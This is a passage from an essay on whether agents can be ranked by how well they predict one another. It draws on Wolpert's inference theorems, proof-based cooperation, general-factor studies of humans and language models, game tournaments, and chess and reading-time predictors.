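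Wolpert's main theorem about pairs is that no two "distinguishable" devices can weakly infer each other. Two devices are distinguishable if their setups don't restrict each other, so that either can receive any question regardless of which question the other receives. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (Wolpert, 2017) illustrates the theorem with two people, here called Nadia and Paul. Nadia has to answer "Will Paul say yes?", and Paul has to answer "Will Nadia say no?"

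Suppose Nadia is asked whether Paul will say yes, and Paul is asked whether Nadia will say no. Each must answer yes or no. If Nadia says yes and is right, Paul also says yes, and he is wrong because she didn't say no. If Nadia says no and is right, Paul also says no, and he is wrong because she did say no. So one of them must be wrong. Neither is trying to defy the other, but the word "no" in Paul's question has the same effect as defiance.

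Wolpert also defines a more demanding relation, "strong inference", which resembles one computer emulating another. A device strongly infers a second one if it can put the second device into any setup it likes and still answer correctly about the conclusion that results. The two relations behave differently:

| | Weak inference | Strong inference |
|---|---|---|
| If A infers B and B infers C, must A infer C? | No | Yes |
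| Can A and B infer each other? | Only if they are not distinguishable | Never |
| Can A infer B, B infer C, and C infer A? | Yes, if each pair is distinguishable but the three setups are not all free at once | Never |

Strong inference is transitive and never mutual, as a ranking requires. A universe can contain at most one device that strongly infers all the others, which Wolpert jokingly calls a "monotheism theorem". These results come closest to supporting the ranking view, although there may be many pairs of devices in which neither strongly infers the other.

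Weak inference, by contrast, doesn't rank devices, because it can run in a circle. It also doesn't require superiority, since a device can weakly infer an exact copy of itself, even when the two are distinguishable, although the copy cannot then infer the original.

### How accurate both can be

The theorem rules out a guarantee of perfect accuracy in both directions. To study lower accuracy, Wolpert assigns probabilities to the possible states of the universe. His measure of how accurately two devices infer each other's yes-or-no conclusions equals a skill score against a coin toss, averaged over the two questions a device can receive. If both questions are equally likely and the devices receive their questions independently, the product of the two devices' scores is at most 1/4. Each device can reach 0.5, for instance, by always answering one question correctly and guessing at the other.

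In Nadia and Paul's case, the limit comes from the times they are asked different questions. When both are asked whether the other will say yes, they can both be right by giving the same answer, and when both are asked whether the other will say no, they can both be right by giving opposite answers. But when one is asked about yes and the other about no, exactly one of them is right, whatever they answer. So at best, both are right half the time and only one is right the other half, which means their accuracies add up to at most 150%. They could each be right 75% of the time (a score of 0.5), or one could always be right while the other is right half the time.

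Wolpert later showed that this limit almost vanishes if the devices' questions are correlated. In a version of his example, both devices have to say whether the other will say yes in 94% of cases, and whether the other will say no in 2%. In the remaining 4%, the mixed cases, they get different questions. Each can then score about 0.98, even though every combination of questions is still possible. The theorem therefore allows near-perfect mutual prediction between agents who seldom come into conflict, but it still constrains opponents, who come into conflict all the time.

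### Programs that prove facts about each other

Two agents can sometimes predict each other exactly, as in a version of the prisoner's dilemma played by computer programs that can read each other's code. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player either cooperates or defects. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

In 2014, Patrick LaVictoire and several co-authors studied programs that cooperate if they can prove that their opponent will cooperate with them, and otherwise defect. If two such programs tried to simulate each other, they would never finish. By searching for proofs instead, they end up cooperating:

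1. Let P be the statement "both programs cooperate".
2. If there is a proof of P, each program can find a proof that the other will cooperate, so each cooperates. Therefore, if P is provable, P is true.
3. The logical system that the programs use can itself prove this conditional statement.
4. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, a system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P.
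5. Each program therefore finds a proof that the other will cooperate, and both do.

The two programs can differ, and one can search for much longer than the other, provided both search for long enough. Against an opponent that always defects, such a program finds no proof of cooperation and defects too. Mutual prediction succeeds because each program acts to make a prediction of cooperation true, whereas a rock-paper-scissors player acts to make the opponent's prediction false. The method relies on exact knowledge of the other program's code, and people don't know one another that exactly.

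Vladimir_Nesov adds that the players need only conditional predictions. An agent can cooperate if it can prove "if I cooperate, the other will cooperate" and "if I defect, the other will defect", without knowing in advance which will happen. It can therefore keep its own decision unpredictable to itself and still get the benefits of cooperation. He sketches this argument but doesn't prove it.

### A forecast of one half

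Opponents cannot count on each other to act as predicted, but they can still correctly forecast the probabilities of each other's actions. In 2015, Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano described an imaginary device called a reflective oracle. It answers questions such as "Is this program more than 50% likely to output heads?", even about programs that consult the oracle themselves. It must answer yes if the probability is above 50% and no if it is below, but it may answer at random if the probability is exactly 50%.

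Defiance has a fixed point when the prediction can be a probability, even though it has none when the prediction must be a definite action. Suppose a defiant program asks the oracle whether the program is more than 50% likely to output heads, then outputs tails if the answer is yes and heads if it is no. If the probability of heads were above 50%, the oracle would answer yes and the program would always output tails, which is a contradiction. If it were below 50%, the oracle would answer no and the program would always output heads, which is also a contradiction. But if the probability is exactly 50%, the oracle can answer yes half the time and no half the time, and the program will then output heads half the time, as required.

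The same solution works for two opponents in matching pennies. If Even thought Odd more likely to choose heads, Even would choose heads; Odd would foresee this and choose tails. The only forecast that can stay correct after both players reason this way is that each chooses heads with probability one half, which, as Brand and Dowe note, is also the game's only Nash equilibrium. Each player then knows the other's probabilities exactly, whichever is more intelligent.

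This success has limited use because neither player can exploit a forecast of 50%. The oracle is also an idealisation that no ordinary computer could fully reproduce.

### When the stronger agent does better by staying predictable

A more powerful agent may even want a weaker one to predict it. In Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle in decision theory, an agent faces a clear box containing $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take both or only the opaque one. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the agent to take both.

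People usually imagine the predictor as far more capable than the agent. In the agent-simulates-predictor problem, the agent has more computing power and can run the predictor's program to find out what it predicted. Whatever the agent finds, the contents of the opaque box no longer seem to depend on its choice, so it takes both boxes to get an extra $1,000. The predictor can foresee this and leaves the opaque box empty, so the agent gets only $1,000. An agent that reliably takes one box, for reasons simple enough for the predictor to follow, gets $1,000,000, so using the extra computing power leaves the agent $999,000 worse off.

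Vladimir_Nesov suggests a way for the agent to restrain itself. The predictor looks for a proof that the agent will take one box, and if it finds none, it predicts that the agent will take both. During an early, short stretch of its reasoning, the agent takes both boxes if it proves that the predictor expects one. The agent cannot find such a proof during that stretch, because the predictor expects one box only when it has a sound proof, which the agent would contradict by taking both. The agent therefore has to decide without knowing the prediction, and may do so by proving that if it takes one box, the predictor will have expected it to. This reasoning may be short enough for the predictor to follow.

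Commenters were not convinced. Wei Dai asked how the agent would know which parts of the world to treat this way. He also argued that if the predictor expects one box, the agent could always prove it by simulating the predictor. Vladimir_Nesov replied that the agent would decide before reaching that proof. He lists a formal proof that the method works as an open problem. Even without a complete solution, the example shows that an agent with more computing power doesn't have to be unpredictable to a weaker one. It can choose to act on reasons that the weaker agent can check, and may profit by doing so.

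### Imperfect predictions between opponents

In rock-paper-scissors, imperfect predictors face a limit on their combined accuracy instead of a contradiction. If Nadia and Paul each always show the sign that beats the one they expect, each wins exactly when their prediction is right. They can't both win the same round, so their accuracies add up to at most 100%. Two players guessing at random would total about 67%, so both can still beat chance. If each is right half the time, each has a skill score of 0.25.

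In matching pennies, two players who both act on their predictions can't both be right more than half the time, because every round has one winner. If Nadia predicts Paul correctly 60% of the time, Paul is right only 40% of the time, and their skill scores are 0.2 and −0.2. This limit applies only when both players use every prediction against each other. Nadia and Paul could each predict the other's choice of drink 90% of the time if neither minds being predicted.

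The theorems also don't show how good real agents are at being unpredictable. Aaronson once wrote a program that invited people to type the letters G and H in any order and tried to predict the next one. It used only crude patterns, such as which letter had more often followed "GGG", and was regularly right about 70% of the time, a skill score of 0.4 against a coin toss. For comparison, he cites a brain-scanning experiment in which researchers predicted which of two buttons people would press with about 60% accuracy, four seconds or more in advance. The people typing could have reduced his program's accuracy to 50% by tossing a coin for each letter.

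## The view that agents predict each other in part, because abilities differ by domain

Aaronson's program could only guess letters, but it correctly predicted what people would type about 70% of the time. Those people can fairly be called more intelligent than the program, since they could also hold a conversation and cook dinner, but this doesn't help anyone work out who will predict whom at this task.

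The partial view generalises from cases like this one. In its strongest form, the argument has four steps:

1. Intelligence is a bundle of abilities, and agents have them to different degrees.
2. Predicting an agent in one domain takes some of these abilities and not others. To guess Paul's next price, Nadia needs to know about costs. To guess whom he will want to hire, she needs a sense of people.
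3. Calling one agent smarter settles who is better at every ability only if that agent dominates the other. Many pairs stand in no such relation.
4. In those pairs, each agent may have the abilities it needs to predict the other in some domains. There is then no "smarter one" who predicts without being predicted.

Dominance would be rare if agents were compared on many unrelated abilities. Suppose that either of two agents was equally likely to be ahead in each of n unrelated abilities. The chance that one dominated the other would be 2^(1 − n), which is one pair in four for three abilities and one pair in 512 for ten. Real abilities are related, and a ranking of agents depends heavily on that relationship.

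The argument applies to pairs such as Nadia and Paul, or a person and a current AI system. It is compatible with ranking other pairs, such as a human and a squirrel.

### Degree, domain and time

The partial view combines three claims, and each could be true without the others. One is that prediction comes in degrees, which on its own leaves the ranking view almost intact. Even if nobody in the office predicted anyone perfectly, Paul would still rank first if he predicted everyone slightly better than they predicted him.

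If Nadia predicts Paul better than he predicts her in one domain, but he predicts her better in another, no single ranking of the two is correct in both domains.

The balance can also change over time, even within one domain. Paul might predict no better than chance whether Nadia will oppose him in the afternoon until he reads her first email of the day. The balance also shifts over longer periods as people's habits change.

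A yearly average can hide differences in how well one agent predicts another. Suppose Nadia predicts Paul's budget requests with a skill score of 0.7 in nine ordinary months and −0.1 in the three months when sales targets fall due and he behaves out of character. Her score for the year is 0.5. If she relies on that average in a target month, she will do worse than by tossing a coin.

### Three domains for two colleagues

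The table compares Nadia and Paul's skill scores in budget meetings and hiring with their scores in a third domain, the drinks machine. Suppose every choice has two options, so the baseline is 50%. Each cell gives the accuracy, then the skill score.

| Domain | Nadia predicting Paul | Paul predicting Nadia | Balance of prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget: for or against a proposal | 75%, 0.5 | 60%, 0.2 | Nadia ahead by 0.3 |
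| Hiring: which of two candidates | 55%, 0.1 | 70%, 0.4 | Paul ahead by 0.3 |
| Drinks: tea or coffee | 80%, 0.6 | 80%, 0.6 | Even |
| Average | 70%, 0.4 | 70%, 0.4 | Even |

The average doesn't show that one person has the edge in the first domain and the other has it in the second. Two people who scored 0.4 in every domain would have the same average, though neither would have an edge anywhere.

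A weighted average can favour either of them. If six of every ten choices concern budgets, and two each concern hiring and drinks, Nadia averages 0.44 and Paul 0.32. If six concern hiring and two concern budgets, she averages 0.28 and he averages 0.40. Neither set of weights is correct in general, because the weights depend on what the two are dealing with that week, and Nadia's skill in budget meetings doesn't help her when they are arguing about whom to hire.

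### What the ranking view already grants

Advocates of the ranking view concede much of this. Yudkowsky calls an agent "cognitively uncontainable" in a domain if an observer can't hold all its possible strategies in mind and can't say precisely what it can and can't do. A strong chess program is uncontainable to a novice within the game, but she can easily contain it in the wider world because she knows it won't knock over the board.

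This makes the standard example of Vinge's principle a case of partial prediction. Nadia can predict that the program will wait for her reply, follow the rules and stop when she closes the laptop, but the program cannot predict when she will close it.

Yudkowsky also concedes that a less competent agent can still surprise people. He thinks most anecdotes about algorithms surprising their programmers come from programs searching where humans find it hard to look. Some weak programs beat much stronger Go programs by leading them into positions the stronger ones misjudge, which may be a related case.

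Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* includes the words "within a domain" in its definition of uncontainability. It reserves "superintelligence" for an agent that performs strictly better than every human on every cognitive problem, an even stronger condition than dominance. Such an agent would leave humans with no ability in which they were ahead, but the definition doesn't show that any particular system meets the condition. A commenter complained that the entry switches between extremely powerful agents and systems that are better than humans at some tasks and worse at others, and wanted methods of control that work across the whole range.

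The concession has a limit, because some domains matter more than others. Arbital counts human psychology as a "rich" domain, one with so many options and unknown rules that superhuman skill in it would strongly imply that an agent could not be contained. An agent with superhuman skill at psychology might gain an advantage in budget meetings, hiring and tea, because each involves predicting a person. The three-domain example assumes that Nadia and Paul don't differ much in any skill that applies to all three.

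### The reply that a large enough gap approaches dominance

The main reply to the objection is that abilities tend to rise and fall together. One learning method can often handle many tasks, so improving the method improves all of them. A developer with a fixed budget often gains most by working on a system's weakest part, which makes its abilities more even. And if an AI system helps design its successor, its general strengths may carry over to everything the successor does.

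If abilities are correlated, an agent that is far enough ahead overall will be ahead in nearly everything, and the few exceptions may not matter. *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, a parody paper, argues that no machine could be larger than a human because "larger" might refer to height, volume or weight. *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?*, a blog post that quotes the parody, says the objection to ranking minds rests on the same kind of quibble. The post concedes that adult humans are not smarter than chimpanzees in every way, but humans can irrigate deserts and eradicate diseases, and chimpanzees survive because humans let them.

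A commenter on the post agreed with much of this but thought that AI systems, however skilled they become, will still do things that look incredibly dumb and are bad for them. They may learn to avoid their weak spots, as people turn on the light before entering a dark room. But the commenter expects that a system attempting something really big will run into tasks it does very badly.

The comparison with chimpanzees is about power, and one agent can have power over another without being better at predicting it. A zookeeper decides when a chimpanzee eats and where it sleeps but may not foresee when it will bite, while the chimpanzee may know exactly when the keeper makes rounds. For the reply to apply to prediction, its defenders need evidence that abilities are strongly correlated, and an argument that the correlation extends to predicting others and being hard to predict.

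### How strongly abilities go together

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed a general factor to explain it. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that later studies have found overwhelmingly positive correlations across tests, populations and cultures. The general factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in people's scores. General factors taken from separately designed sets of tests correlate at above 0.95, so the result doesn't depend much on who wrote the questions.

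Language models also seem to have a general factor, and a larger one. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) found that it accounts for about 66% of the variance in a sample of 591 models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75%, from a factor analysis of 156 models on ten tests. Krakauer got 90% from 19 models and five tests.

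That last figure partly reflects how fast the models improved. Later models did better than early ones at everything, so any two tests will correlate across the whole period. When Krakauer removed the time trend, the general factor's share fell to 77%. The share also seems lower among newer models. On four tests, it was 92% for eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 64% for four models released from September 2024 onward. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are far too few to establish a decline.

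He also looked for smaller groups of abilities beneath the general factor. After he removed that factor, competition mathematics still correlated positively with graduate-level science, and simple arithmetic with writing code. Seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, and the ten averaged −0.24. Removing a component that five tests share about equally forces this average to be roughly −0.25 for any set of models, so it is little evidence about these ones. The correlations between particular pairs of tests are more informative. For example, a model that was unexpectedly good at simple arithmetic tended to be unexpectedly bad at advanced science.

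An earlier study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell et al., 2023), analysed 29 models and found separate factors for comprehension, reasoning and language modelling instead of a single factor. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that comprehension correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling. These results are compatible with a general factor, since correlated factors may well have something in common. But the correlations are moderate, so one model can easily be better at comprehension while another is better at reasoning.

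Epoch AI, a research organisation, rates models on its Capabilities Index, which uses the single-score approach of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. GPT-5 scores 150, and GPT-6 Astra, released a year later, scores 167. The index assumes a single dimension, so the scores alone can't show that one dimension is enough. The evidence for that is how well the scores predict results on separate tests.

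Ilić and Gignac interpreted their factor as achievement, meaning mostly knowledge and skills that the models had already acquired, rather than intelligence. Predicting an unfamiliar colleague is a different kind of task, because the predictor has to learn how that person behaves, often from very few examples.

### Why a general factor does not order a given pair

A general factor describes a population. It shows how far scores on different abilities move together across many agents, but not which of two particular agents is ahead in a particular ability. A simple model shows the difference. Suppose that each agent has a general level g, and that each of its ten abilities combines g with a part s that is specific to that ability:

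ability i = √ρ × g + √(1 − ρ) × sᵢ

Here g and every s are independent and follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and ρ is the correlation between any two abilities. If agent A's general level is d standard deviations above B's, the chance that A is ahead in a given ability is

P = Φ(d × √(ρ / (2(1 − ρ))))

where Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. The chance that A dominates B is P^10, because A has to be ahead ten times. If ρ is 0.5, the general factor accounts for 55% of the variance, which is typical of people. If ρ is 8/9, it accounts for 90%, as in Krakauer's sample of language models.

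| A's lead in general level (standard deviations) | Factor of 55%: ahead in one ability | Factor of 55%: dominates in all ten | Factor of 90%: ahead in one ability | Factor of 90%: dominates in all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.1% | 50% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 64% | 1% | 84% | 18% |
| 1 | 76% | 6% | 98% | 79% |
| 2 | 92% | 44% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 3 | 98% | 84% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

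Two people chosen at random typically differ in general level by about one standard deviation. In the model, the person with the higher level is then ahead in any given ability about three times out of four, but is ahead in every ability only 6% of the time. So even with a strong general factor, each person in most pairs can be better than the other at something.

The table also supports the reply. With a lead of three standard deviations, dominance is likely even when the general factor is no stronger than it is in people. With a general factor of 90%, a lead of one standard deviation is usually enough. If the reply is right about very large gaps, the objection applies mainly to agents of roughly similar overall ability.

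Where that boundary lies depends on the population. Krakauer's models range from Llama 2, released in 2023, to reasoning models from late 2024 and after. A population with such a wide spread of ability will have a large general factor, just as school tests would correlate more strongly if both six-year-olds and sixteen-year-olds took them. Among sixteen-year-olds alone, differences between subjects would matter more. Differences between domains probably also matter more among the leading AI models in any one month.

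The model also assumes that no agent has an exceptionally strong or weak ability. If Paul has practised one skill for twenty years, or a machine has no long-term memory, the specific parts will not follow a normal distribution, and an agent with a large general lead may still be behind in that area.

### Uneven profiles

Machines do have such exceptions. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, divided human mental ability into ten domains, each worth 10 points, and adapted tests for people to score AI models. A total of 100 means that a system matches a well-educated adult. GPT-5 scored 57:

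| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total doesn't show the full marks in mathematics or the zero for storing new memories. That zero matters for prediction. Nadia knows Paul's habits because she remembers five years of them. An agent that stored nothing new would have to start learning them again each morning, however well it reasoned, unless someone kept notes for it. Hendrycks and colleagues list theory of mind under on-the-spot reasoning, a separate domain from memory storage, so an agent could be good at inferring what Paul thinks today but unable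 to learn what he is usually like.

In the same table, GPT-5 clearly dominates GPT-4, since it is ahead in seven domains and level in the other three. One agent can be at least as good as another in every domain even when both have very uneven profiles. Showing that two agents can't be ranked therefore requires showing that each is better than the other in at least one domain.

It is harder to compare machines with people using this table, because the scale stops at the level of a well-educated adult. An adult with full marks would appear to dominate GPT-5, even though a machine may know far more facts than any person. Hendrycks and colleagues write that current systems are narrower than educated humans but "far smarter on some specific tasks".

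Weak spots can also disappear quickly. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to discover, and humans can solve all of them. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, no leading AI model scored above 0.50% when the test was released in March 2026. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% on the foundation's standard setup. It scored 99.9% on a setup that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context.

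Both sides can use this result. In March, models that did well on graduate-level science questions failed at puzzles that people can solve, which is the kind of crossing profile the objection depends on. Six months later much of the gap had closed, as we would expect if the reply is right. The two September scores also show that a model's profile depends on its tools, so a list of its weaknesses should state the date and the setup.

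### Ten games and 39 models

Games allow a more direct comparison, because the agents play each other. In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) had ten language models at a time play chess, poker and Werewolf, a game in which villagers try to work out which players are secretly werewolves. The models' ranking was clear within each game but not consistent across games.

Gemini 3 Pro had the highest chess rating, at 1325. GPT-5 mini was rated 525, so by the Elo formula Gemini 3 Pro should score about 99% against it. At poker, GPT-5 mini finished last by a long way but won 65% of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5.2 was 392 rating points behind Gemini 3 Pro at chess but beat every opponent at poker.

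Poker is closer to a test of prediction than chess is. The researchers gave each model the full history of a 100-hand match and showed it both players' cards after every hand, so that it could learn its opponent's habits. But the results measure winnings, and a model may predict its opponent well and still bet badly. Even within poker, which model is better can depend on the measure. Grok 4 won the third most money overall but had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents.

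Plomecka, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, extended the comparison to 39 models and ten games, including draughts, bargaining and a word-association game, and fitted one rating per model across all ten. In their first release, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had almost the same rating, 247.0 and 243.3. Yet Opus 5 won their matchups in all the combinatorial board games except chess, while Sol won at poker by 118 matches to 82 and at bargaining by 8 to 2, with 12 draws. The two models closely resemble Nadia and Paul, who had equal averages but each led in a different domain.

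Differences in effort may explain part of this gap. In the board games, Opus 5 used 1.7 to 2.9 times as many reasoning tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) per turn as Sol. Sol used more than twice as many as Opus 5 in poker and bargaining. Perhaps each model was better at the games it thought harder about, in which case changing the settings could change which model does better at a game without changing the models' abilities.

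The same study also gives some support to ranking models. Fifteen AI researchers rated how much each game requires each of six skills, such as planning and social reasoning, and Plomecka and colleagues used the ratings to build a skill profile for each model. One model, Gemini 4 Carbon, was at or near the top on all six. But a model could lead on every skill and still lose at one game, because each skill score is a weighted average over all ten games. Gemini 4 Carbon's overall rating was 63 points above the runner-up's, which means an expected score of only 59% against that model. Its expected score against the lowest-rated of the 39 models was 88%.

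The overall ranking was also fairly stable. Plomecka and colleagues tried six other ways of combining the results, and their figures imply that each changed the order of only about 20 to 31 of the 741 pairs of models. So the choice of weights, which was decisive for Nadia and Paul, made little difference to most pairs. But a model that ranks higher than another overall can still rank lower in a single game, and the researchers list the assumption that each model has one consistent strength among the limitations of their rating.

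### Cycles of advantage

Agents can fail to form a line even within one game. If A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A, no ranking fits all three results. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, proved that games such as Go have room for enormous cycles. Their proof constructs players that behave as follows:

1. Each player has its own number and spells it out in code with its opening moves.
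2. Each player reads the other's number and looks up the pair in a table that states who should win.
3. The player that should lose then loses on purpose.

The table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, including a cycle. This works for 47 players in tic-tac-toe and at least 2^1000 in Go. These players are unrealistic, because no serious competitor would identify itself and then lose on purpose. The proof shows that the rules allow cycles, but not that cycles occur between agents that are trying to win.

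To study more ordinary play, Czarnecki and colleagues created about 1,000 programs per game by varying how far ahead the programs searched, and included some that tried to lose. They then sorted the programs into layers of similar strength and measured how common rock-paper-scissors cycles were within each layer. The cycles were most common in the middle layers and much rarer among the very strong and very weak programs, so a plot of the results is shaped like a spinning top. Players of middling strength often have styles that counter one another, while results among the strongest players depend almost entirely on skill.

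Records of human play show the same pattern. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) counted three-way cycles in data from two online chess sites. *JiangJun* (2023) counted them in more than 10,000 games of xiangqi, or Chinese chess, and found most cycles among strategies with average win rates between 40% and 60%.

This favours the ranking view for strong players of a single game, but Blotto, a game that consists almost entirely of prediction, is an exception. Two players secretly divide their troops among several battlefields, and whoever sends more troops to a battlefield wins it, so success depends on guessing where the opponent will be weak. Czarnecki and colleagues found that the layers in Blotto kept growing as the players improved, because stronger players have to mix more and more strategies to avoid being exploited. Greater skill therefore did not sort the players into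 a single ranking.

### What would show that a line is close enough

To find out whether one number per agent is enough for prediction, researchers would have to measure prediction directly, because test scores only record how well an agent answers questions and game results only record who wins. They could have every agent in a large group forecast every other in many domains, with the same information and time. Each pair would then have a balance of prediction in each domain, as in the table for Nadia and Paul.

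Four findings together would favour placing agents on a single line. For nearly every pair, the same agent would be ahead in nearly every domain. One number per agent, fitted in some domains, would forecast the balance in other domains about as well as separate numbers for each domain could. Cycles, in which A out-predicts B, B out-predicts C and C out-predicts A, would be rare. The order would stay the same when researchers repeated the measurements some months later. Nadia and Paul's results would count against a line, because the best single number for each implies an even balance in every domain, which is wrong by 0.3 in two domains out of three.

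Whether an overall ranking is enough to compare two models may depend on how far apart they are. Researchers might find, for instance, that when two models are 30 points apart on Epoch AI's index, the higher one leads in 95% of domains, but when they are 5 points apart, it leads in only 60%. People could then safely use the ranking for the first pair, but would need full profiles of the models' abilities by domain for the second.

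Even a perfect general factor in predictive skill would support only half of the ranking view, which also says that better predictors are harder to predict. The polynomial model showed that predicting well and being hard to predict are separate quantities. Researchers would have to measure both for each agent and check whether they rise together. Models trained to predict human chess moves provide some evidence on how hard agents are to predict, but the factor analyses provide none because they don't measure how predictable a test-taker is to others.

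## Whether greater ability brings better prediction of less able agents

The best chess programs have played far better than any person since about 2005. On the ranking view, they should therefore predict human moves well. On the partial view, predicting weaker players is partly a separate skill that a program may lack however well it plays. Chess is useful for comparing these views because researchers have measured both how well programs play and how often they correctly predict a person's move.

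### Strong chess programs as predictors

In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) tested two families of chess programs on games people played on the website Lichess. Stockfish searches through possible continuations and scores the resulting positions with rules that experts wrote. Leela also searches, but it scores positions with a neural network that learned by playing against itself. Each program's forecast was the move it would have played in the person's place.

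The researchers sorted the games into nine bands by the players' ratings, from 1100 to 1900. The average rating on the site was 1525. For each band they drew 10,000 games and removed the first few moves, which players often know by heart, and moves made with under 30 seconds left. That left about 500,000 positions per band.

Stockfish predicted the person's move 33–41% of the time, and no version of Leela did better than 46%. Within each family, stronger versions generally predicted people better than weaker ones. This was true even for weak players, as the ranking view implies, so the strongest available version of Stockfish is the best one for predicting an 1100-rated player. Part of the reason is that people often play good moves, especially when a position has only one, and a stronger program finds more of them.

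But the programs did not distinguish between stronger and weaker players. One version of Leela predicted players' moves correctly 40% of the time, whether they were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900. It was right when a player chose the same move it would have played, and it had no way of predicting that a weaker player would make a weaker move.

### How Maia learned from human games

To predict people better, the researchers kept the type of neural network that Leela uses but trained it on human games. Their program, Maia, consists of nine networks. They trained each one on 12 million games from one rating band to predict the player's next move, whether or not it was good.

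| Program | Highest accuracy in any band | Band |
|---|---|---|
| Leela, weakest version tested | 26.3% | 1100 |
| Leela, strongest version tested | 46.0% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, searching 1 move ahead | 39.1% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, searching 5 moves ahead | 35.4% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, searching 15 moves ahead | 41.1% | 1900 |
| Maia, trained on 1100-rated players | 50.8% | 1200 |
| Maia, trained on 1900-rated players | 52.9% | 1900 |

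Maia's accuracy in predicting players' moves ranged from 46% to over 52%. It was lowest when the network trained on 1900-rated players predicted the moves of 1100-rated players, but this still equalled the best result of any Stockfish or Leela version. Each Maia network was most accurate for players rated near those it was trained on. Maia also predicted large mistakes better than Leela did, though every program predicted good moves more accurately than bad ones.

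The size of Maia's advantage depends on the baseline. When the baseline is a blind guess among 20 legal moves, the strongest Leela has a skill score of 0.43 for predicting 1900-rated players and Maia has 0.50, so playing strength alone gives a predictor most of Maia's score. When the baseline is to assume that the player will make Leela's move, Maia's skill score is only 0.13.

Maia does not use tree search, the process of looking ahead through possible moves and replies before choosing. Strong chess programs depend on it, but when the researchers added a small amount of search to Maia, its accuracy at predicting human moves fell by 5–10 percentage points. For example, taking a pawn might look natural but lose a knight three moves later. A program that searches finds the loss and rejects the capture. A player rated 1100 may well miss the danger and take the pawn, in which case the program's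 prediction is wrong.

Later programs have used search without becoming less accurate at predicting human moves. Allie, which learned from the full sequence of moves in human games, predicted 55.7% of moves correctly without search and 55.9% with an adaptive form of it. Search probably lowers accuracy only when it looks further ahead than the player does.

### Better predictors since Maia

Maia-2, from 2024, replaced the nine networks with one. *Playing Dumb* (2026) describes the network as taking a position and both players' rating categories as input, so a user can keep the position fixed and ask what a stronger or weaker player would do. Its published accuracy, averaged across skill levels, is 53.25%.

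Maia-3 has the best result so far. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) tested it on 884,049 positions from fast games, and it predicted the move played 57.1% of the time. On the same positions, Allie with search reached 55.9%, Maia-2 52.0% and the original Maia 51.6%.

Much of this progress came from giving the predictor more information. *Otter* (2026) describes a program that was right 47.61% of the time when given only the position, and 55.23% when also given the game's history and timing. Making the predictor larger has mattered less. The largest of Maia-3's three versions, with 79 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), was only 1.7 percentage points more accurate than the smallest, with 5 million.

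Monroe and colleagues also put the same type of network into Leela and trained it on Leela's games against itself. The network raised Leela's rating by over 100 points and helped Leela beat Stockfish in several tournaments. So the same design can produce a stronger player or a better predictor of people, depending on the data it is trained on.

These figures are for predicting a typical player of a given rating, and predicting a particular person takes more data. *Matilda* (2026), which describes a program built on Maia-3, reports that extra training on one person's games improved the original Maia's accuracy by 4–5 percentage points, but only with at least 5,000 games. With about 1,000, the ordinary Maia was often more accurate. A newer method that starts from similar players needs only about 20 games.

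### Better at predicting words, worse at predicting readers

Language models learn by predicting the next word of a text. Readers also form expectations, and they read a word faster when they expect it. Researchers can therefore use a model's surprise at each word to predict how long people will spend on it. The usual measure is

surprisal = −log₂ p

where p is the probability that the model gave to the word. A word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and less likely words have more.

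For years, language models that predicted text better also fit people's reading times better. From about 2022, studies of more powerful models found the reverse. Oh and Linzen (2025), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, reproduced both trends in two sets of data. As models got better at predicting words, their fit to the reading times first rose and then fell. In one dataset, people pressed a key to reveal each word of a story or article, and in the other, people had their eye movements tracked as they read newspaper editorials.

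Oh and Linzen think that the newer models have learned and retained too much to predict human reading well. A child has met at most 100 million words by the age of 12, whereas Meta's Llama 3 learned from as many as 15 trillion and so has probably learned that Elvis Presley was born in Tupelo. Suppose a model gives "Tupelo" a probability of 90%, a surprisal of 0.15 bits, but a reader who doesn't know the answer would give it 2%, or 5.6 bits. The model's surprisal then implies that the reader will pass quickly over a word that makes her pause. Models also keep an exact record of earlier words, so they can predict the return of a minor character whom most readers have forgotten.

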